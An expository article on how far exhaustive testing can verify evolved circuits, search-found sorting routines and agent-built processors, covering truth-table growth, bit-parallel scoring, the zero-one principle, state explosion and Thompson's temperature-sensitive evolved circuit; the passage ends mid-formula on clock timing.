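# How far exhaustive testing can verify machine-generated hardware and software designs

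## What does it mean to test a design on every input?

Exhaustive testing means running a design on every input it can receive and comparing each result with what the design should do. An ordinary computer can do this for a small digital circuit in a fraction of a second, which settles whether the circuit computes the right function. Processors, large programs and most neural networks have far too many possible inputs to test them all, as computer scientists have understood since the 1960s. Search programs, learning methods and language models now produce circuits and software that no person wrote, and these designs still need to be checked.

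### Designs that no person wrote

To evolve a circuit, a computer repeatedly mutates candidate circuits, changing them slightly at random, and keeps the best. Researchers have evolved circuits this way since the 1990s. Vasicek's *Bridging the Gap Between Evolvable Hardware and Industry Using Cartesian Genetic Programming* gives a 4-bit multiplier as the most complex of the small arithmetic circuits from the field's early years. It multiplies two whole numbers from 0 to 15.

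Search can also produce short programs. DeepMind's AlphaDev system builds a sorting routine one processor instruction at a time and receives a reward for correct output and speed. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reports a routine that sorts three items in 17 instructions, where the best human-written version needed 18. A standard C++ library now includes AlphaDev's routines.

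Some methods need only examples of a design's inputs and outputs. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) describes one that worked out the logic of a whole processor from such examples within five hours, without any program code. The finished chip ran Linux and performed about as well as Intel's 80486SX, a processor from the early 1990s.

Language models write chip descriptions as well as ordinary code, and other software turns those descriptions into circuit layouts. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave a language-model agent a 219-word requirements document. In 12 hours, the agent built several versions of a simple processor, VerCore, down to the layout file that a factory needs. Other projects involve people more. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a human set the goals, approved the work and decided when to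 stop, while agents wrote the processor's description and carried out the verification.

A trained neural network is also a machine-generated design. It is a large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good enough. AlphaDev uses such a network to rate the possible next instructions, given the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory. Nobody needed to verify the network, because a bad rating only makes the search less successful. The sorting program that the search produced had to pass its own test.

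### Inputs, memory and right answers

The input space of a design is the set of all inputs it can receive. A circuit with n binary input wires has 2^n possible inputs, since each wire can be 0 or 1 regardless of the others. A 4-bit multiplier has eight input wires and therefore 256 possible inputs. Engineers call one assignment of values to all the input wires a test vector, and an exhaustive test of the multiplier runs all 256.

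Listing the inputs takes some care even in small cases. A program that sorts three numbers purely by comparing them can receive an enormous number of triples, but only the order of the numbers affects what it does, and there are 13 possible orders, including ties. Mankowitz and colleagues count this way and get 4,683 test sequences for six items and 47,293 for seven. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, enumerated the correct three-item programs on a notebook computer, but they tested their candidates only on the six orders of three different numbers, reasoning that the order of equal items does not matter. However, a program can pass all six of those tests and still fail on ties. Suppose it copies one value when a comparison gives "less than" and another when it gives "greater than". If the two numbers are equal, it copies nothing, and a stale value can end up in the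 output.

The multiplier is a combinational circuit, so its outputs depend only on its present inputs. A sequential circuit has memory, so its outputs also depend on earlier inputs, and testing each input once does not cover everything it can do. An exhaustive test must cover the circuit's behaviour space, which is all combinations of inputs and internal states, in every order in which they can occur. Processors are sequential. VerCore's general registers alone hold 31 numbers of 32 bits each, or 992 bits in total, so they can be in 2^992 different states, a number with 299 digits.

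One of VerCore's early errors depended on instruction order in this way. The processor starts the next instruction before it has finished the current one, so after a jump it must discard whatever it started by mistake. In the faulty version, the instruction right after a jump ran anyway and wrote a wrong value to a register. Both instructions could work correctly when tested alone, because the error occurred only when one directly followed the other.

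A test also needs something to compare the output with. A specification states what a design must do. It can be a truth table (a list of the right output for each input), a reference model or a logical formula. Ullrich and Hack's formula for sorting requires that each output is no larger than the next and that every value occurs as often in the output as in the input. The oracle is whatever decides whether a test's output is right. For VerCore the oracle was Spike, an existing simulator of the same instruction set. The agent compared its processor with Spike on many test programs and traced every discrepancy to its cause.

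*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 work by William Howden. It defines an ideal oracle as one that always gives the right answer, and says nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. A truth table for a small multiplier is one of those cases. Spike, by contrast, is a large human-written program that could contain mistakes.

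### How fast the input space grows

Each additional input bit doubles the number of vectors. The times below assume one billion tests a second.

| Input bits | Possible inputs | Time for all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | a quarter of a microsecond |
| 20 | 1.05 million | about 1 millisecond |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 54 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 208 days |
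| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 trillion years |

Making a machine k times faster adds only log2(k) input bits to what it can test exhaustively in the same time. Since 2^10 is 1,024, a thousandfold speed-up adds about ten bits. In 18 minutes, the faster machine would test every input of a 50-bit circuit, while the slower one would finish a 40-bit circuit. A millionfold speed-up adds about twenty bits, and testing the 100-bit circuit would still take 40 million years.

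Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, did this calculation for a real component. His university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, which makes 54 input bits. Each multiplication took tens of microseconds, so testing every input would have taken more than 10,000 years. At a billion tests a second, it would take 208 days, which a determined manufacturer could manage. But a multiplier for 32-bit numbers has 64 input bits, and testing them all at the same speed would take an impractical 585 years.

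Most circuits in industrial use are larger than this. Vasicek surveys the public collections of circuits that engineers use to try out design tools. The earliest, from 1985, includes circuits with up to 207 inputs, and he considers a circuit complex if it has at least a hundred. Storage is a limit as well as time. A truth table for 40 inputs and a single output bit takes up 137 gigabytes, and each additional input doubles its size.

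### Dijkstra's remark and where it fails

Dijkstra concluded from the multiplier that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence", a line programmers still quote. A tester who treats a design as a black box, and sees just its inputs and outputs, can only sample. Any feasible sample is a negligible part of the whole, so entire classes of critical cases may go untried. The multiplier will compute only a negligible part of all possible products during its lifetime, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so the user must require all of them to be right. The requirement is stricter for the components of a large system. If each of N components is correct with probability p, Dijkstra puts the chance that the whole is correct at roughly p^N. For a thousand components, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, that is about 37 per cent.

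Taken literally the remark is too strong, as Hillel Wayne points out in the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function has a finite set of inputs, trying them all proves it correct. The exact conditions are that the input space is finite and the test covers all of it, that the design has no memory, and that the oracle is correct. Each condition does real work:

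- If the test leaves out one vector in a million, the design may be wrong on that one.
- If the design has memory, a right answer today does not guarantee a right answer to the same input after a different history.
- If the oracle contains a mistake, a design with the same mistake passes.

Dijkstra's multiplier would have met all the conditions in principle. What it lacked was an input space small enough to get through.

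Goodenough and Gerhart proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* that a properly structured test can demonstrate the absence of errors even if it doesn't cover every input. The theorem is useful in practice only where someone can show that the test is reliable, which is hard for tests that omit some inputs.

In *The Humble Programmer* (1972), Dijkstra called testing "hopelessly inadequate" for showing that no bugs remain, and urged programmers to develop a program and the proof of its correctness together. Formal verification grew out of this idea. It means proving mathematically, without running the design, that a model of it meets its specification for all inputs covered by stated assumptions, whereas testing means running the design itself on particular inputs.

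An example from Dijkstra's notes illustrates the difference. Two variables satisfy 0 ≤ r < dd. A program halves dd and then, if dd ≤ r, subtracts dd from r. The relation 0 ≤ r < dd still holds afterwards, and checking two cases proves this for infinitely many pairs of numbers. After the halving, r is less than twice the new dd. If dd ≤ r, the subtraction therefore brings r below dd without making it negative. If dd > r, the program leaves r unchanged, and the relation already holds.

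The proof does assume that halving is exact. On a machine that rounds half of 3 down to 1, the starting values r = 2 and dd = 3 end as r = 1 and dd = 1, and the relation is false. One test run with those values would expose this problem, which the proof alone does not reveal. Software can now apply such reasoning to real code. The documentation of the sorting library djbsort (2026) describes tools that analyse compiled sorting programs and prove them correct for all possible inputs.

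### Why the origin of a design matters

Dijkstra thought the only hope was to open the black box and use its structure. A person's design usually has a structure to use. Sekanina, in *Evolvable Hardware*, describes conventional design as a systematic transformation of an abstract model into an implementation. A reviewer can follow the steps and ask, for instance, why a multiplier has a certain row of adders and whether the reason is sound. Evolution generates candidates and tests them. It also starts from a statement of the required behaviour, but no abstract model exists before the circuit does, and engineers may end up with a circuit that meets its specification without knowing how or why. The best-known case Sekanina describes is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved in the 1990s to tell two tones apart. Thompson analysed it carefully but could not build a reliable simulation of it.

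Passing a test is weaker evidence of correctness for a design found by search than for one written by an engineer. An engineer who understands multiplication will normally design a multiplier that gets untested products right for the same reason it gets the tested ones right. A search rewards candidates only for passing the tests, so it does not favour those that are also correct on other inputs. Vasicek, citing earlier experiments, warns that if even one test case is left out while evolving a circuit from gates, there is a high chance that the resulting circuit will violate the specification. Nearly all the assurance for such a design therefore has to come from checking its behaviour, either by running it or by proving something about it.

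Sometimes people can explain afterwards why a design works. Mankowitz and colleagues did so for one of the instructions that AlphaDev removed. The classic three-item method computes the smallest of A, B and C, but an earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so computing the smaller of A and B is enough.

Designs from language models, however, can come with many stated reasons. The agent that built VerCore began with a detailed design proposal and then wrote reviews. In one review, it approved the multiplier after working through seven scenarios cycle by cycle. The agent also wrote in the proposal that a jump would clear out the instruction behind it, but the early version failed to do this. The comparison with Spike caught the error. A machine's explanation therefore has to be checked against the circuit, as a human engineer's does, since people also write accurate plans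 and then build something else.

Testing methods may depend on who made the design. After a talk on software verification in May 2026, someone with a long career in testing safety-critical systems said that many successful techniques rely on knowing what kinds of bugs humans create, and asked whether agent-written code requires completely rethinking them. *Questions and answers on AI and verification* (Meyer, 2026) lists this question among those still unanswered.

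## How are small machine-generated designs tested completely?

A program that evolves a small circuit usually tests every candidate on every combination of input values, because it uses the results to choose which candidate to keep. The search succeeds only when a candidate gets every output right, so the finished circuit has already passed an exhaustive test. Researchers have evolved circuits with up to about 20 inputs this way. Exhaustive testing also works for some short programs.

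### How a circuit evolves

Cartesian genetic programming (CGP) is a popular method for evolving digital circuits. It grew out of work by Julian Miller and colleagues in the late 1990s, and *Cartesian Genetic Programming* (Miller and Thomson, 2000) presented it as a general way to evolve programs. The name refers to a grid of nodes, each holding one gate, such as AND, OR or XOR (which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ). A node takes its inputs from the circuit's inputs or from nodes in earlier columns, so signals never loop back and the circuit has no memory. Many researchers now use a grid with a single row.

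CGP writes each circuit as a list of integers. It numbers the circuit's inputs from 0 and continues the numbering through the nodes. Three integers describe a node: two give the sources of its inputs and the third gives the type of gate. The last integers in the list name the nodes that supply the circuit's outputs. Take a circuit that adds two one-bit numbers, and let 0 stand for AND, 1 for XOR and 2 for OR. Its list could be:

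0 1 1 | 0 1 0 | 2 3

Here the circuit's inputs are numbered 0 and 1. Node 2 combines them with XOR to give the sum bit, and node 3 combines them with AND to give the carry. The final pair of integers selects nodes 2 and 3 as the circuit's outputs. Larger circuits need much longer lists. *Towards Highly Optimized Cartesian Genetic Programming* (Hrbacek and Sekanina, 2014) allowed 800 nodes for evolving 4-bit multipliers, which makes a list of 2,408 integers.

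A mutation replaces some of the integers, usually no more than 5 per cent, with random legal values. In the small adder, changing the third integer from 1 to 2 turns the XOR gate into an OR gate. Many mutations do not affect the circuit's behaviour, because they alter nodes whose signals never reach an output.

In each generation, the program typically makes between 1 and 15 mutated copies of a single parent and tests them. The best copy becomes the next parent if it scores at least as well as the old one. Because a tie is enough, the circuit can keep changing while its score stays the same, and a change that makes no difference now may become useful later.

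The score is the number of correct output bits over the whole truth table. The small adder has four possible inputs and two outputs, so a perfect score is 8. The mutant with the OR gate gives a wrong sum only when both inputs are 1, and scores 7. For a 4-bit multiplier, a perfect score is 256 × 8 = 2,048. Some researchers count errors instead and look for a score of zero:

errors(p) = Σ ones(p(x) ⊕ T(x))

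The sum runs over all 2^n inputs x. T(x) is the correct output and p(x) is the candidate's output. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives a 1 in each bit position where the two outputs differ, and "ones" counts those 1s.

### Testing 64 inputs at once

An ordinary processor works on 64 bits at a time. If each bit position in a word belongs to a different test vector, a single AND instruction computes an AND gate's output for 64 vectors.

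The small adder has four input combinations, so a four-bit word can hold one value for each. Across these combinations, the first input bit takes the values 0011 and the second 0101. Applying XOR to these two words gives 0110, the correct column of sums. The mutant's OR gate gives 0111. Applying XOR to the correct and mutant columns gives 0001, where the 1 marks the mutant's only error. Processors can count the 1s in a word with one instruction, so scoring takes little time.

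A 4-bit multiplier has 256 input vectors, which fill four 64-bit words, so a complete test takes four passes through the circuit. In each pass, six of the eight inputs run through all 64 of their combinations while the other two stay fixed, at 00 in the first pass, then 01, 10 and 11. Vasicek and Sekanina's *How to Evolve Complex Combinational Circuits From Scratch?* puts the work at k × 2^(n−6) operations for a circuit with k gates and n inputs, where n is more than six. A conventional 4-bit multiplier with 67 gates therefore needs 268 operations plus the scoring, which together take well under a microsecond.

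Testing 64 input combinations at once lets a computer handle six more input bits in the same time, since 64 is 2^6. Many processors also have 256-bit registers, which add two more bits and allow the multiplier to be tested in one pass. Hrbacek and Sekanina used these registers and translated every candidate into machine code before running it. On an adder with 20 inputs, which has over a million vectors, 10,000 generations took 9 seconds instead of 154. Each candidate took about 0.2 milliseconds.

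### Where the method stopped

Even so, according to Vasicek, the most complex combinational circuit evolved directly in the field's first two decades had only around 20 inputs and tens of gates.

Multipliers quickly become harder to evolve as they get larger. In *Bidirectional Incremental Evolution in Extrinsic Evolvable Hardware* (2000), Kalganova noted that a 2-bit multiplier took about 5,000 generations and a 3-bit one between 3 and 10 million, and predicted that a 4-bit one would take billions. She therefore divided the truth table into parts, by output or by the value of one input, evolved a circuit for each part and then joined the circuits.

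Faster computers and better programs later made 4-bit multipliers routine without such division, but 5 bits remained very hard. Vasicek reports that a 5-bit multiplier needed more than 170 times as many evaluations as a 4-bit one, although each evaluation took only four times as long. This figure is rough, because the paper he cites, by Hrbacek and Sekanina, gives running times and includes only one 5-bit run. Total processor time on 60 computers rose from an average of 3.2 core-hours for 4 bits to 548 for 5 bits, also a factor of about 170. If each evaluation took four times as long, the number of evaluations rose only about 43-fold. On either reading, the number of candidates grew far more than the time needed to test each one.

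Three separate problems limit the method: the search has to find a correct circuit, each evaluation takes longer as inputs are added, and the truth table grows. Complete testing causes the longer evaluations and sometimes the growth of the truth table.

A circuit can be easy to test completely but still very hard to find by evolutionary search. Vasicek and Sekanina tried to evolve a set of standard benchmark circuits, with 100 three-hour runs for each. One circuit had 9 inputs and 19 outputs. Testing a candidate on all 512 input combinations took only eight passes, but every run failed, and the best candidate got about 90 per cent of the output bits right. Another circuit, with 16 inputs and one output, had 128 times as many input combinations, yet 92 of the 100 runs found it.

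Part of the difficulty is that the score may not show how close a circuit is to being correct. A parity circuit outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. A 30-input version needs only a chain of 29 XOR gates. But as Vasicek points out, the XOR of any 29 of the inputs is right for exactly half of the vectors, so a circuit one gate short of the answer scores the same as one that always outputs 0.

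In *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming in Evolving Boolean Functions*, Dang, Kalkreuth and Opris (2026) studied a simple form of CGP that scores candidates on the complete truth table. They proved that the expected number of evaluations needed to build an AND of n inputs grows only polynomially with n and the number of available gates. They also proved that the search for an XOR of n inputs almost certainly takes exponential time if the supply of XOR gates is limited.

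A truth table holds more information than the total score, however, and a better mutation can use it. Hodan, Mrazek and Vasicek (2020), in *Semantically-Oriented Mutation Operator in Cartesian Genetic Programming for Evolutionary Circuit Design*, select one input of one gate and run all the vectors twice, with that input forced first to 0 and then to 1. This reveals which value would give the right output for each vector. The program then connects the gate to the existing signal that best matches those values. It found 10-input parity circuits in about 600 generations on average, and its results for multipliers were also much better than before:

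| Multiplier | Test vectors | 64-bit passes | Average generations | Average time | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 16 | 1 | 164 | 0.03 seconds | 100% |
| 3-bit | 64 | 1 | 5,977 | 1.3 seconds | 100% |
| 4-bit | 256 | 4 | 85,253 | 39 seconds | 100% |
| 5-bit | 1,024 | 16 | 712,077 | 43 minutes | 27% |

The averages cover only the successful runs, which were 4 out of 15 for the 5-bit multiplier. Even so, 43 minutes on one processor core is far less than 548 core-hours, and the program still ran every vector. But the circuits were very wasteful. The 5-bit multipliers averaged about 4,500 gates, while a conventional design needs 113.

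Improving the search does not shorten a complete test. For a benchmark circuit with 28 inputs, Vasicek and Sekanina estimated that one generation of an evolutionary search would take almost 10 seconds with the full truth table, so three hours would be enough for only about 1,100 generations. They replaced the table with a binary decision diagram, a graph that represents a Boolean function compactly and lets a program count the wrong outputs without testing every input combination. The search could then run 110 million generations in three hours, and 54 of the 100 runs found a correct circuit.

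Even with faster evaluation, all 100 runs failed on a 23-input circuit with fewer gates, despite running for 230 million generations each. Faster evaluation alone took the method past 20 inputs, so Vasicek doubts that the search is always the main obstacle to progress, though researchers had widely blamed it.

One of the benchmark circuits has 41 inputs and 32 outputs. Its truth table would fill 8.8 terabytes, and someone would have to produce it before the search could begin. A complete test needs such a table only if the oracle looks up stored answers. For a multiplier, the computer can calculate each correct product during the test, which saves the storage but does not reduce the number of test vectors.

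Much recent work evolves approximate circuits, which save power or chip area by allowing small errors. Galeta and Sekanina (2026), in *Genetic Programming with Transformer-Based Mutation for Approximate Circuit Design*, added a neural network that proposes mutations. For several error limits, the resulting multipliers offered better trade-offs than those in a highly optimised public library. The multipliers in *CircuitsDNA* (2026) have four accuracy settings, each with a limit on the worst error. They take two 8-bit numbers, and the researchers ran all 65,536 possible input pairs to measure power consumption. During evolution, the researchers also used a SAT solver, a program that can prove no input breaks a limit.

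### Programs short enough to test on every input

A function that takes one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer can test them all in seconds if the function is fast. Many small routines in ordinary software take a single 32-bit input, including those that compute the square root or sine of a single-precision number, which is stored in the common 32-bit format for fractions.

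A routine that computes the absolute value of a whole number can be wrong for only one input. The usual 32-bit format runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest number has no positive counterpart. On most machines, a routine that flips the sign of negative numbers returns the lowest number unchanged but is correct for every other input. A million random tests would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including that input. A complete test always includes it and will report the error if the oracle calculates the right answers with more than 32 bits.

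A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has 64 input bits, so even simple addition is out of reach.

Exhaustive testing suits superoptimisation, the search for the shortest or fastest sequence of instructions that computes a given function. Henry Massalin's 1987 superoptimizer tried sequences in order of length and ran each on a few values to discard the wrong ones. A sequence that passes this test may still fail on other values. If its only input is a 32-bit number, running it on every possible value shows whether it is correct, and only the few sequences that pass the first test need this check.

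AlphaDev found its 2023 sorting routines through a similar kind of search, testing the unfinished program after each new instruction. For three items, it tested the program on all combinations of sequences of three elements, according to Google DeepMind (2023). Mankowitz and colleagues report that the best five-item program had 42 instructions, compared with 46 for the human benchmark, and that the four-item program had 28, the same as the benchmark.

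The routines sped up very short sorts considerably but long ones only slightly. On one Intel processor, sorting three 32-bit integers took 55 per cent less time than with the library's earlier code, but sorting 262,144 of them took only 1 per cent less. Ullrich and Hack showed by enumeration that the three-item case did not need AlphaDev's learned network.

Testing became a bottleneck as the number of items grew, and it already slowed AlphaDev's training considerably at six items. Mankowitz and colleagues used an old theorem about sorting to reach eight.

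### How a theorem can make a small test complete

A comparator takes two numbers and puts the smaller on its first output and the larger on its second. A comparator network sorts a list by applying comparators in an order that does not depend on the numbers. According to the zero-one principle, a network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones also sorts every sequence of any numbers.

The proof shows that if a network fails to sort some list of numbers, it must also fail on a list of zeros and ones. Suppose it puts a larger number b before a smaller number a. Replace every number in the original list with 1 if it is at least b and with 0 otherwise. This replacement never reverses the order of two numbers, although it can make them equal. Each comparator therefore moves the zeros and ones just as it moved the numbers they stand for. The output then has a 1 where b was, before a 0 where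 a was, so the network has failed to sort the new list.

For example, a network with two comparators might compare positions 1 and 2, then positions 2 and 3. It turns the list 3, 2, 1 into 2, 3, 1 and then 2, 1, 3, which is wrong because 2 comes before 1. Replacing numbers of at least 2 with 1, and the rest with 0, turns the original list into 1, 1, 0. The network turns this into 1, 0, 1, which is also wrong.

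The saving grows quickly with the number of items:

| Items | Sequences of zeros and ones | Orders without ties | Orders with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 13 |
| 6 | 64 | 720 | 4,683 |
| 8 | 256 | 40,320 | 545,835 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 2.1 × 10^13 | 5.3 × 10^15 |

At a billion tests a second, testing a 16-item sorting network on every ordering of 16 distinct items would take almost six hours, while testing it on all 65,536 sequences of zeros and ones would take 66 microseconds. Bit-parallel simulation reduces the work further by testing 64 sequences at once. It can do this because the smaller of two bits is their AND and the larger is their OR, so each comparator takes two bitwise operations. A network of 60 comparators then needs 1,024 passes of 120 operations each, or about 123,000 operations.

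The zero-one principle does not hold for every sorting program. AlphaDev's programs use conditional moves, instructions that copy a value only if the latest comparison had a certain result. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program of this kind that sorts all 16 sequences of four zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. Replacing numbers with zeros and ones can turn "less than" into "equal", and a conditional move may then copy a value it would not have copied with the original numbers. The proof of the principle does not apply to such programs because it requires both runs to follow the same steps.

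They restored the principle by restricting the programs. Whenever a comparison finds two equal bits, any conditional move that depends on it must have that same bit in both its source and its destination, so the result is the same whether or not the move happens. They proved that a program sorts every input if it obeys this rule on all sequences of zeros and ones and sorts them correctly. The same runs can check both conditions, so seven items need only 128 tests. The restriction may rule out some correct programs, possibly including the shortest. Within it, AlphaDev still beat the human benchmarks by three instructions for six items, two for seven and one for eight.

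A test much smaller than the input space can be complete if a theorem shows that it is sufficient for every design of a certain kind, and the design being tested is of that kind. A comparator network is easy to recognize from how it is built. Evolved circuits made of ordinary gates have no such shortcut, because gates can compute any Boolean function. For any input vector a tester leaves out, there is a circuit that is wrong only on that vector.

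The correct output of a 30-input parity function depends only on how many inputs are 1, so 31 table entries describe the function completely. If a circuit's output also depended only on that number, 31 tests would be enough. But an evolved circuit may treat its inputs differently from one another, and unless someone proves that it does not, a complete test takes all 1.07 billion input vectors.

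## What can a test on every input still miss?

A complete test shows that a circuit gave the right output once for each input, under the conditions of the test. The circuit can still fail because of something it has stored, because the chip is running hotter or faster, or because the list of right answers contains a mistake. A concurrent program can also fail on an input it handled correctly before.

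### Memory multiplies the cases

For example, a 32-bit counter might have a single input, called enable. On each clock tick, the counter adds 1 if enable is 1 and keeps its value if enable is 0. After its highest value, 4,294,967,295, it should return to 0, but a faulty version could stay at that value.

The enable input can only be 0 or 1, so a tester can try both values in two clock cycles. Starting from 0, the counter correctly stays at 0 when enable is 0 and moves to 1 when enable is 1. The fault appears only on the 4,294,967,296th cycle with enable at 1, when the counter stays stuck at the highest value, which it reached one cycle earlier. A chip that runs a billion cycles a second reaches the fault in 4.3 seconds, but a simulation that runs 10,000 cycles a second takes five days. In a device that counts milliseconds, the fault would appear after 49.7 days of continuous use.

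A sequential circuit's behavior depends on its present input and its present state. With n input bits and m bits of memory, there are up to 2^n × 2^m = 2^(n+m) pairs of input and state to check, and the specification must give the right output and next state for each. If the circuit starts in the right state and handles every pair correctly, it will be in the right state after every step, however long the input sequence. The number of pairs is finite. Gordon and Bentley, in *Evolving Hardware*, put the number of test cases for a sequential circuit at infinity, which is true of input sequences because they can be any length.

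| Circuit | Input bits | Memory bits | Pairs | Time at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit multiplier | 8 | 0 | 256 | a quarter of a microsecond |
| The same, adding its products to a 16-bit total | 8 | 16 | 16.8 million | 17 milliseconds |
| 32-bit counter with enable | 1 | 32 | 8.6 billion | 8.6 seconds |
| Multiplier with a 32-bit total | 8 | 32 | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| Multiplier with a 64-bit total | 8 | 64 | 4.7 × 10^21 | 150,000 years |

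Each additional bit of memory doubles the number of pairs, just as each additional input does. Engineers call this growth state explosion.

A circuit may never enter some of its possible states. A counter that runs from 0 to 9 needs four bits of memory, which have 16 possible states, but in normal use it enters only ten, called its reachable states. To find them, a program starts from the reset state, applies every input, notes any new states and repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. Model checking, a kind of formal verification, works with sets of reachable states. A fault in an unreachable state does no harm unless a disturbance, such as a dip in the power supply, puts the circuit there. A decimal counter that lands on 12 might cycle between 12 and 13 until someone resets it.

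Checking pairs also requires the tester to know where all the memory is and to be able to set and read it. A 4-bit multiplier with a hidden counter could pass all 256 tests and then start giving wrong products after a billion operations. Cartesian genetic programming rules this out because signals in its grid only move forward. Anyone who relies on the 256 tests is also relying on that fact about the wiring.

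### Thompson's tone detector

Adrian Thompson searched for a circuit that could tell two tones apart, and he allowed loops and almost everything else in the design. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) ran every candidate on a real chip instead of simulating it. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells. A memory on the chip sets what each cell computes and which neighbours it takes signals from, so a computer can change the circuit by rewriting that memory. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, and 1,800 bits described each circuit.

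The input was a square wave of either 1 or 10 kilohertz, and the output had to stay at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The circuit had no clock or external components to time the wave, either of which would have made the task trivial. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, but one cycle of the slower wave lasts a millisecond, so the cells had to feed signals back to one another to bridge the gap in timescale.

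The search kept a population of 50 circuits. For each one, the equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the average output voltage. The score depended on how far the averages for the two tones differed. In earlier experiments, Thompson had recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1. Those experiments failed because evolution needed a measure that rewarded very small improvements.

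The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500, the output looked right apart from infrequent spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks.

Thompson then used a program to find which cells the final circuit needed. It held randomly chosen cells at a constant 0 or 1 and kept each change that did not lower the score. The circuit needed only 32 cells, some of which had no path of connections to the output. Holding most of these unconnected cells constant had a small effect, such as stray pulses or a slight delay. But the circuit performed badly when Thompson held one of them constant, even though no other cell used its result. He suggested that such cells might affect the circuit through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic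 coupling. After later analysis, timing seemed the likely cause, because the unconnected cells all lie on or beside the path of signals whose delays are critical. Gordon and Bentley note that some of the circuit's mechanisms remained unexplained even after months of analysis.

The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. The chip's case stayed within about 5 °C of 31 °C during evolution, and the finished circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C, the output for the faster tone began to drop briefly to 0 volts. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output for the slower tone began to jump briefly to 5 volts.

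When he loaded the same design into another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Gordon and Bentley report that the design also did not transfer properly to a different chip. The 1,800 bits and the two tones stayed the same, so a test that varied only the tones could not have revealed any of this. Temperature and the choice of chip affected the output as much as an input would, but neither has a short list of values that a tester could work through.

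### Evolving for other chips and temperatures

Evolved circuits on other chips, including modern ones, have shown these problems too. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reported that the frequencies of evolved oscillators depended on the temperature and on the particular piece of silicon. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator without a clock on a modern FPGA and then loaded it into three others of the same model. Two produced no output, and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero, and the oscillator recovered when the chip cooled.

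They also built a simple oscillator by hand, a chain through all the cells in the chip's central column. It ran on all four chips they tried, at between 9.4 and 9.9 megahertz. The chips therefore differed in speed by about 6 per cent, which changed the oscillator's frequency but did not stop it. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes a repeat of Thompson's tone experiment that also produced a working circuit on a modern chip.

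Thompson's proposed remedy, in 1996, was to test each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. He later tried this with five chips. According to Gordon and Bentley, he started from the final population of the tone experiment and evolved it further on FPGAs kept at the limits of the conditions he wanted to cover, including temperature, power supply, manufacturing differences and the circuit's position on the chip. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases.

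In a further experiment, Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell again tested candidates under a range of conditions and also supplied a 6-megahertz clock signal, which evolution could use or ignore. The resulting circuit used the clock, and an ordinary digital simulator reproduced its behaviour exactly, which nobody had managed with the original tone detector. Because the experiment combined the clock with harsher testing, it does not show which of them made the exact simulation possible.

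Further evolution can also remove robustness that a circuit already had. Gordon and Bentley report experiments by Adrian Stoica and colleagues, who took circuits that had failed at extreme temperatures and evolved them further under those conditions until they worked. The circuits then often performed worse at normal temperatures, where they had been perfect. The tests have to keep including a condition if evolution is to preserve good behaviour under it. Thompson accepted that no set of tests could include every combination of conditions.

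Conversely, a circuit that works in simulation may not work in real hardware. John Koza and colleagues evolved many analogue circuits in a simulator, and some relied on currents far too high for any real component. Stoica's group found that circuits evolved on a chip might also not work in a simulator, so they tested some candidates in each generation in software and others on a chip. For a set of simple logic gates, they added tests at several voltages, temperatures and loads. Some gates failed when the group ran all the tests, but those that had faced the full range of tests also worked on a custom-made chip.

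### Glitches, clock speed and the rules of digital design

The truth-table tests that score most evolved circuits calculate the value each gate settles on but leave out the time it takes to settle. Suppose part of a circuit computes A OR NOT A, which should always be 1, and the NOT gate takes one nanosecond to respond. When A changes from 1 to 0, the OR gate briefly receives two zeros, and its output may dip to 0 for about a nanosecond, which engineers call a glitch. A test that waits for the output to settle gives the right answer for both values of A, but a counter attached to that output could count the glitch as a pulse.

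A test on every input can still miss glitches, because they also depend on the previous input. A 4-bit multiplier has 256 inputs but 256 × 255 = 65,280 possible changes from one input to another, and each change may produce different glitches on different chips.

Clock speed matters for a similar reason. A simple 32-bit adder passes a carry from each position to the next, as a person does on paper. If each position takes 0.1 nanoseconds, adding 1 to 4,294,967,295 takes 3.2 nanoseconds, because the carry has to travel the whole way. Most additions finish much sooner. The clock period T must satisfy

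T ≥ t(store) + t(logic) + t(setup)

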